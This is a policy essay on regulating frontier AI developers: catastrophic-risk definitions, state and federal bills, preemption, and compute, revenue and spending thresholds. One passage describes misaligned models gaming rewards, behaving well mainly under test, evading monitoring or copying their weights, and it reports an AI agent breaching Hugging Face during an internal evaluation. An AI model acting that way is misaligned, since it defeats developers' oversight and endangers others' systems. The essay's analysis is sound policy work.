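# Rules for frontier AI developers: preventing catastrophe while limiting the power of leading companies

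## The three risks, the leading companies and the state of the rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Few companies do this because it takes enormous computing power. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) lead in both the strength of their models and revenue. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US Congress have passed or proposed rules for frontier developers to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, biological weapons and a loss of human control over AI. Many of these legislators also want to keep the leading companies from turning a technical lead into unchecked power, to leave other developers room to work, and to decide when a company may publish a model for anyone to download.

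Statutes need a more precise test than "highest capability". The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of computation. Computation is only a proxy for danger, but officials can calculate it in advance, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until training is well under way.

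### Weights, open and closed

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, shut accounts and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Users can then study, adapt and run the model without sending their data to a supplier, but the developer gives up the controls that a closed model allows. Users can train away the refusals, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer similarly loses control, at least over the thief's copy.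 In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that he thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

### How the harm would arise

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed materially in one of three ways: by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which uses much the same figures and lists three sources of harm: a biological weapon, a cyberattack and escape from the developer's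 control. In November, the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories had involved no widespread deaths and no damage on this scale. Legislators therefore have to reason from what models can do and from smaller accidents.

To carry out a damaging cyberattack, attackers have to find a flaw in a piece of software, write code that exploits it, get from the first machine to the ones that matter, and stay unnoticed long enough to do harm. Few people have the skills to do all this, which has protected many poorly defended systems. A model that could do most of this work would let a small group attack many targets at once. Hospitals, power companies and payment networks share enough software that one flaw could expose many of them. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first, but their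 success depends largely on whether they get access before attackers do and how quickly operators install the repairs.

Biological misuse depends more on know-how. Published research already covers a good deal of what an attacker would want to read, but turning it into a working weapon takes laboratory judgement, which people usually learn from experienced colleagues. The fear is that a model could stand in for such a colleague and help someone with modest training get past the points where they would otherwise fail. The FRONTIER Act follows this reasoning, since it counts only assistance "that is not publicly available" and excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A contagious agent also keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, and a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software fix, so a single successful attack could be enough to cause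 a catastrophe.

A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, can cause harm even without a malicious user. Developers do not write a model's aims directly. They reward certain behaviour in training and infer the aims from how the model behaves. The model may learn to get the reward in some other way, or to behave well mainly when it appears to be under test. This matters more once the developer gives it tools, long tasks and access to company systems, because it could then work around monitoring, copy its weights elsewhere or break into other computers in pursuit of a goal. A model can cause such harm without being publicly released. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Recursive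 self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, would add to the problem because a flaw in one generation could pass into the next with fewer people checking for it.

### Four aims that pull against one another

The rules aim to prevent catastrophe, limit the power of the leading companies, leave others room to develop, and treat open weights sensibly. Problems arise when a single provision has to serve two of these aims, though few legislators would object to any one of them.

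Rules meant to prevent catastrophe can also strengthen the leading companies. If a law requires months of outside testing before every release, OpenAI can absorb the cost, but a challenger with a tenth of its revenue might not be able to. The law would then protect the companies it was supposed to restrain from smaller competitors. Even without a law, talk of safety may have this effect. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the big laboratories were building a moat by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers.

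The goals of preventing catastrophe and leaving room for development conflict mostly over delays. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The wait would give evaluators a chance to find defects, but it would also delay the next model for hospitals and software-security teams with legitimate uses for it.

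Publishing a model's weights greatly weakens a government's emergency powers. An order to suspend a model works while the model is only on its developer's servers, but after publication it can't stop the copies that others have downloaded. A ban on publication would solve this problem, but universities and smaller firms would lose the only advanced models they can run without a leading company's permission. Open release therefore makes the first aim harder to achieve and the second and third easier.

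Exempting small developers gives newcomers room to compete, but it can also make the leading companies harder to restrain, because it gives them a reason to move risky work into a small subsidiary. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act combines the revenue and spending of affiliates when it sorts developers by size.

### Why voluntary commitments lost credit

For several years, developers mostly regulated themselves through their own policies. The best known was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which required stronger safeguards for stronger models and included a pledge to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy with effect from 24 February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also drops the unconditional pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.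 The news site Semafor reported the change that month under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The reasoning behind the exception is that a company that stops alone loses ground, while the danger from its rivals' models remains. Amodei gave a geopolitical version of this argument in his November outline. He called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build the technology first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The argument has force, but it means that a promise to pause binds least when the race is closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners.

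Anthropic was not alone, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules. In its article *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball claim that each of the three leading developers has, over two years, "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments". They give no examples, so the article doesn't show how serious the retreats by OpenAI and Google were. They are still right that no outside standard prevented any developer from changing its policy.

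Two leading companies have held back training when no law required it, a real sacrifice in a fast-moving market. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, and its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. But in both cases the company alone decided when to stop and what was safe enough to resume. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the centre and were choosing their own evaluators.

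The White House accord of 29 September 2026 kept this arrangement in place. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police", and Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It has no legal force, so a signatory that abandons it faces embarrassment but no penalty.

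Voluntary arrangements had also left the companies unsure what to expect. In early June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later that month, by ARI's account, the administration in effect restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Under such a scheme, developers have no published standard to meet and the public cannot be sure that the next intervention will rest on evidence.

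### The instruments in December 2026

States were the first to turn developers' voluntary promises into law, and they did so cautiously. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Much of the new law therefore requires what developers had already volunteered to do, above all write a safety framework.

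| Instrument | Latest dated step | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Among the state frontier statutes by July 2026 | State law |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 | Duties in application since 2 August 2025 |
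| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House introduction on 23 July 2026 | In committee |
| Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act | Section-by-section summary of 19 November 2026 | No bill text yet |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of 19 November 2026 | No bill text yet |

All three federal entries are still some way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, hoped in September for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably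 have to reintroduce them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in the next Congress of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It adds that Trahan, whose party will control the House agenda, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

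The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate measure with the same name.

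An AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks it could probably get. But Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax", and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects that a bill weak enough to win that many votes might be of little use.

### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

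The largest dispute over the federal bills is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which overrides weaker state rules but lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which bars states from going further on the same subject even if the federal rule turns out to be too weak.

Earlier attempts at preemption went further than the current ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband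 Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure has sometimes stopped state bills without federal preemption. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on frontier AI safety was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

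Obernolte and Trahan brought the question back to Congress in June with a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended for three years all state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, where development means anything a developer does before deployment, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State rules on chatbots and other uses would have stayed in force. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in a commentary that Congress should not pass the draft, although it would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

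The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower subject than the draft it grew out of. As introduced, it bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets and mentions no expiry date. On 19 November, Trahan changed the clause to set a minimum standard, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive.

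The argument for a maximum is that rules should be uniform, because a developer offers the same model in all 50 states and cannot easily train a different version for each. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. CCIA estimates that uniform rules would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also covers state AI laws of every kind,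 and by CCIA's count, legislatures enacted 131 of them in 2025 alone. The cost argument is weaker for the frontier statutes than for AI law in general, because there are only three, they resemble one another, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with ample legal staff.

Supporters of a maximum also argue that it would protect people in more states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defends the June draft by saying it would turn the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. People in the other 47 states would gain from that, but they would gain just as much from a national minimum.

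The case for a minimum is that states can correct mistakes faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing the three-year freeze and warning that the industry would use such a clause in court against state measures generally. On 18 November, for example, California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state, which Bureau of AI described in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the state could be sued over any part that touched auditing or reporting, but Trahan's revision would let it go ahead wherever its rules were stricter.

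A federal floor can be hard to apply because somebody must decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose federal law requires developers to report any serious incident within three days, while a state requires reports within one day but for fewer kinds of incident. Neither law is clearly stricter, and a developer may have to comply with both until a court rules. Butler responds that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave few states with a reason to add more, and that courts can resolve direct contradictions under ordinary conflict rules.

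The two camps are closer on catastrophic risk than their slogans suggest. Fiefia would leave catastrophic dangers that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. ARI would accept federal preemption of state law on matters such as catastrophic-risk testing if the federal law first sets mandatory standards with independent checks, and if complying with it doesn't give companies immunity from lawsuits. ARI opposes a federal maximum that comes before a strong federal rule, but the leading companies have an interest in that sequence. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Judging by the years of voluntary rules, a federal minimum is the safer choice until a federal regulator has shown that it can keep its standards current, because only Congress could fix a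 weak or outdated maximum.

Votes in Congress may favor the opposite outcome. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject any bill that makes the federal standard a ceiling, while Obernolte, a longtime advocate of preemption, has not yet endorsed Trahan's floor. Without Republicans like him, a bill has little chance of surviving a veto.

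## Which developers the rules should cover

A legislature must first decide which developers have to comply, which it does by setting a coverage threshold. Current laws and proposals use four kinds of threshold: training compute, revenue, research spending and measured capability. All four are proxies for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and some are better than others.

### What the four thresholds stand for

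Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a proxy for capability because more computation and data have reliably produced better models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much. Training a frontier model costs so much that a compute threshold exempts universities and ordinary businesses.

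Training compute became a weaker proxy for a model's capabilities in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such models do better when they use more computation while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Training o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the group may be more dangerous than a single large model above the threshold.

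People can disagree about how much computation went into training a model. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, restart failed runs from an earlier point, and may one day let models keep learning while customers use them. A statute has to specify which of these operations count toward its threshold. Two states with the same threshold could count differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to choose the method that keeps its total below.

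Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and, more loosely, for how many people depend on its products. Accountants already report it, but a revenue test can miss a laboratory that trains a dangerous model before it has sold anything. A $500 million threshold for total revenue would also cover a supermarket chain with a small AI laboratory because of its grocery sales. Counting only AI revenue avoids the second problem, but requires deciding how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

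Research spending shows how seriously a company is trying to reach the frontier, and the company spends this money before it has the resulting model or revenue. Spending is a poor measure for a developer that copies the leaders' methods cheaply, and it depends on what a company counts as research in its accounts.

Measured capability is the threshold most directly tied to danger. A rule could apply, for instance, to any model that can carry out a cyberattack without help. But evaluators disagree about how to measure such abilities, which may emerge or change during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer would have an incentive not to look for dangerous properties if finding them brought it under the law. Capability is therefore a poor way to decide which developers must start testing, though it can still be used to cover a model that the other thresholds missed.

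### The tests in the laws and proposals

California's SB 53 classifies developers by both compute and revenue. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to "large" ones, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue grew from nothing to $2 billion within one year would therefore not face those duties until the following January.

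New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered some models derived from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

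Illinois's SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups with these two laws, probably gives similar results.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of which company developed it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria, so the Act is the only law or proposal discussed here with a working capability test.

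The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The June draft relied on a $500 million revenue test, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version the U.S. House of Representatives received in July adds a spending test and measures both revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, recalculated each month. Spending includes training, security and evaluation, whether the company records it as an expense or an investment, so a company can't lower its total by reclassifying that spending.

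Anthropic's June 2026 framework sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. According to Baker Botts, a developer above that threshold would be covered if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Instrument | Compute | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year, for the heavier duties |
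| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None |
| FRONTIER Act, basic tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year |

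### Five developers under the same tests

Five invented developers show how much the details matter. None has affiliates, all their revenue comes from AI, and the sums given are annual and do not change from year to year.

- The market leader trained its model with 5×10^26 FLOP and earns $70 billion.
- The start-up used 3×10^25 FLOP, earns $40 million and spends $300 million on research.
- The laboratory used 2×10^26 FLOP and spends $3 billion on research, but has no revenue.
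- The foreign publisher used 5×10^25 FLOP for an open-weight model, earns $200 million and spends $600 million on research.
- The adapter took an existing model and trained it further with 10^23 FLOP.

| Developer | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic risk | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | Large | Covered | Very large, if it spent $10 billion on AI in three years | Covered |
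| Start-up | Outside | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Laboratory | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Covered once it offers the model in the EU | Basic tier | Covered |
| Foreign publisher | Outside | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Outside | Outside |
| Adapter | Probably outside | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |

The US rules leave the start-up out deliberately. Obernolte said his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The EU covers the start-up because its compute threshold is ten times lower and its law makes no general exception for size. When EU legislators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, it covered a handful of models around the level of GPT-4. It now covers a company with $40 million in revenue, which would have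 to carry out much the same risk assessments as the market leader.

The laboratory is the most worrying case. It has trained a model with twice the computation that defines a frontier model and spends $3 billion a year, yet the American laws regulate it less strictly than a company with a weaker model and a successful chatbot. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on the model when releasing it. It would not need a safety framework or an annual audit, because these apply only to the large tier, which requires revenue as well as spending. If it used the model only inside the company, it would not have to publish the release report either. The government could still issue an emergency order, but it would know little about the model beforehand.

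Legislators probably meant the $50 million revenue floor to spare young companies, but because the large tier also has a $1 billion spending test, the floor spares only very rich ones. Dropping the floor would be simpler than replacing "and" with "or" in the large tier, which would not quite work because any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue would then qualify. New York's original spending test would also have covered the laboratory if it had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier training, so the amendment that aligned New York with California created the gap there.

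Anthropic's proposal closes this gap by covering developers that meet either of two financial tests. Anthropic clearly has an interest in this, since the tests would also bind a well-funded challenger to it, but the argument for covering the laboratory is the same whoever makes it. The low compute threshold makes no difference in this example, because with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP the framework would still cover the market leader and the laboratory and leave out the other three.

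The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a similar gap. It covers a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the prior year, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The laboratory's model has earned nothing, so the bill would not apply. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

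The FRONTIER Act expressly extends to foreign commerce, so the foreign publisher escapes the American rules only because it uses too little training compute. Over three years it would earn $600 million and spend $1.8 billion, which would qualify it for the large tier, so one training run above 10^26 FLOP would bring it under the rules. Until then, the drafters are in effect assuming that a model with a tenth of the leader's training compute can't do catastrophic harm. That assumption is risky for a model with published weights, because the weights can't be recalled if it proves wrong.

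The FRONTIER Act seems intended to exclude the adapter, but its wording is loose. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the adapter started from the foreign publisher's model, the total would be 5.01×10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. If it started from a model above 10^26 FLOP, a strict reading would make it a frontier developer even though its own work used a thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more sensible, because a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. An adapter who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals would still not be covered, so preventing this kind of misuse requires rules for the original release or for the person who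 commits the misuse.

### Regulating the company or the model

The laboratory and the adapter raise the broader question of whether the law should apply to models at all. Ramakrishnan and Ball, who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the Carnegie paper, argue that it should apply mainly to companies. Their sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Of the five developers, it would cover the laboratory and, on any realistic budget, the market leader.

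Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that many risks don't come from any single model. A company may guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing about biological threats, and a weaker model that has dangerous biological data. Testing each model alone might reveal little of the danger they could pose together. An official who can examine the company's operations as a whole has a better chance of noticing it.

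Company rules also avoid the need to define a "new model". If a developer must file a report for each new model, somebody has to decide whether an update, a new tool or a combination of old models counts. Under a company rule, the developer could report at fixed intervals on any new dangerous capability in whatever it is training or running, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, American law regulates drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

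A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such structures, and that the attempt would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms near the frontier. This is a reasonable reply, but the law's wording has to support it. SB 53 counts companies under common control "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate refers only to control through an intermediary, so read literally, it might miss a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Congress could fix this with a small change to the definition.

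Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that a spending test covers too few developers. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, companies well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and the rules would still not cover the foreign publisher with its $600 million budget. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models might become necessary, but such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more trust in protecting critical infrastructure, and maintain that the leading developers would need special oversight in any case.

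A spending test also has some of the technical difficulty it is supposed to avoid. The sample clause covers work aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could dispute for years. When the same chips serve customers and train models, accountants would have to decide how much of their cost counts as research. Still, mistakes matter less than under a compute test, because a company that spends $10 billion a year is covered however its accountants allocate the cost of chips.

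The American statutes already mix the two approaches by using a model's training compute to identify the company, then requiring the company to manage risks across its operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step. The better version would bind a developer that exceeded either the compute threshold or the spending threshold, with lighter duties for a company that exceeded only the first and had little money. It would cover the laboratory and the developer whose powerful reasoning models each use slightly less than 10^26 FLOP. It would not cover the foreign publisher, so a capability test would still be necessary for models below both thresholds.

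### When a fixed compute line goes out of date

Compute thresholds become outdated as computing power gets cheaper and companies buy more of it, because models that are no longer near the frontier come to exceed them. Belfield, writing in 2024, thought a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. The present American threshold would then be one two-thousandth of the largest run, and regulators might spend much of their time on models that by then pose no unusual danger. He notes that the threshold was meant to rise over time so that it would affect only a small number of systems.

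Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today drops below a threshold *T* after log(*C*/*T*) / log(*r*) years. If it falls to a third each year, developers could match the market leader's 5×10^26 FLOP model with 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half, and with the foreign publisher's 5×10^25 FLOP in just over two years. If it only halves each year, those times become about 2.3 and 3.3 years. These rates are illustrative, but at either one, developers would be able to reach a capability that is closely supervised today with less compute than the threshold within a few years.

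A lower threshold only delays this. Moving from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP delays it by about two years at the faster rate, but immediately covers companies like the start-up. Spending thresholds also become less effective over time, because a capability that needs less compute costs less. They can still identify the companies at the frontier, but not every developer that has reached a fixed level of danger.

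Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which danger legislators are most worried about. If the main danger comes from capabilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But if a certain level of help with a biological weapon is dangerous whoever provides it, the threshold should fall as that level becomes cheaper to reach. These laws cover both kinds of risk, and a single threshold can't be adjusted to suit both.

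In California, only the legislature can change the definitions that determine which developers are covered. The state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether and how to update them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This keeps elected members responsible for who is covered, but a recommendation has no effect until they pass a bill. A federal proposal described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would be even slower. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for its 10^26 test, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

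The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The bill directs the Under Secretary to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms, but the thresholds could not be lowered even when those advances required it. This restriction protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach. It also means that all lobbying over the thresholds would be for covering fewer companies.

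The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold through delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can also designate individual models, so it is the best equipped to keep up with both kinds of change. But developers below the threshold can't be sure that the rules won't later cover them. Congress could limit that uncertainty by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold only after publishing evidence that models below it have a specified dangerous capability, and with the same 180 days' notice. For an open-weight model, that notice could come too late, because the weights may already be public when the evidence appears.

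## Duties against cyber and biological misuse

A law that covers a developer has to say what the developer must do about people who would use a model to break into computers or make a biological weapon. Such a rule can work in six steps. Legislators define the harm, provide for tests of whether a model could contribute to it, and set the level of capability at which the developer has to act. The developer then adds safeguards, someone checks that they work, and the developer reports failures. A mistake at one step affects the later ones. For example, if a test misses a danger, the safeguards that depend on that test are never applied.

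### From defining the harm to reporting a failure

The federal definition of catastrophic risk dates from the U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER Act keeps the draft's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage but changes much of the wording around them.

| Point | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
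|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same, plus cyber weapons |
| Number of incidents | No limit stated | Harm must come from a single incident |
| Public information | Help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available | The same, and a general exclusion for information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model |
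| Fall in a company's share value | Not mentioned | Does not count as property damage |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | Reportable incident | Not reportable in itself |

Adding cyber weapons closed a gap in the June draft, which counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. That definition would have excluded a model that wrote the attack code for a human hacker, however much damage the hacker did.

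The single-incident requirement creates a new gap. Suppose criminals use a model to find one flaw in billing software and then extort 60 hospitals over two months, costing each hospital $20 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but a developer's lawyers could argue that there were 60 separate incidents. Congress could prevent this by counting all attacks in the same campaign as one incident.

The new exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one.

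The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines the harm in numbers but lets each large developer decide what level of risk requires action. The developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies "risk thresholds" and assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One company might act when a model can help an expert cause harm, and another only when it can guide a beginner. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could reduce such differences through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which are due within 180 days of enactment. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes mandatory third-party tests of every model above a compute threshold, covering four areas that include cyberattacks and biological weapons. Common tests would make results comparable, but someone would still have to decide which results are too dangerous.

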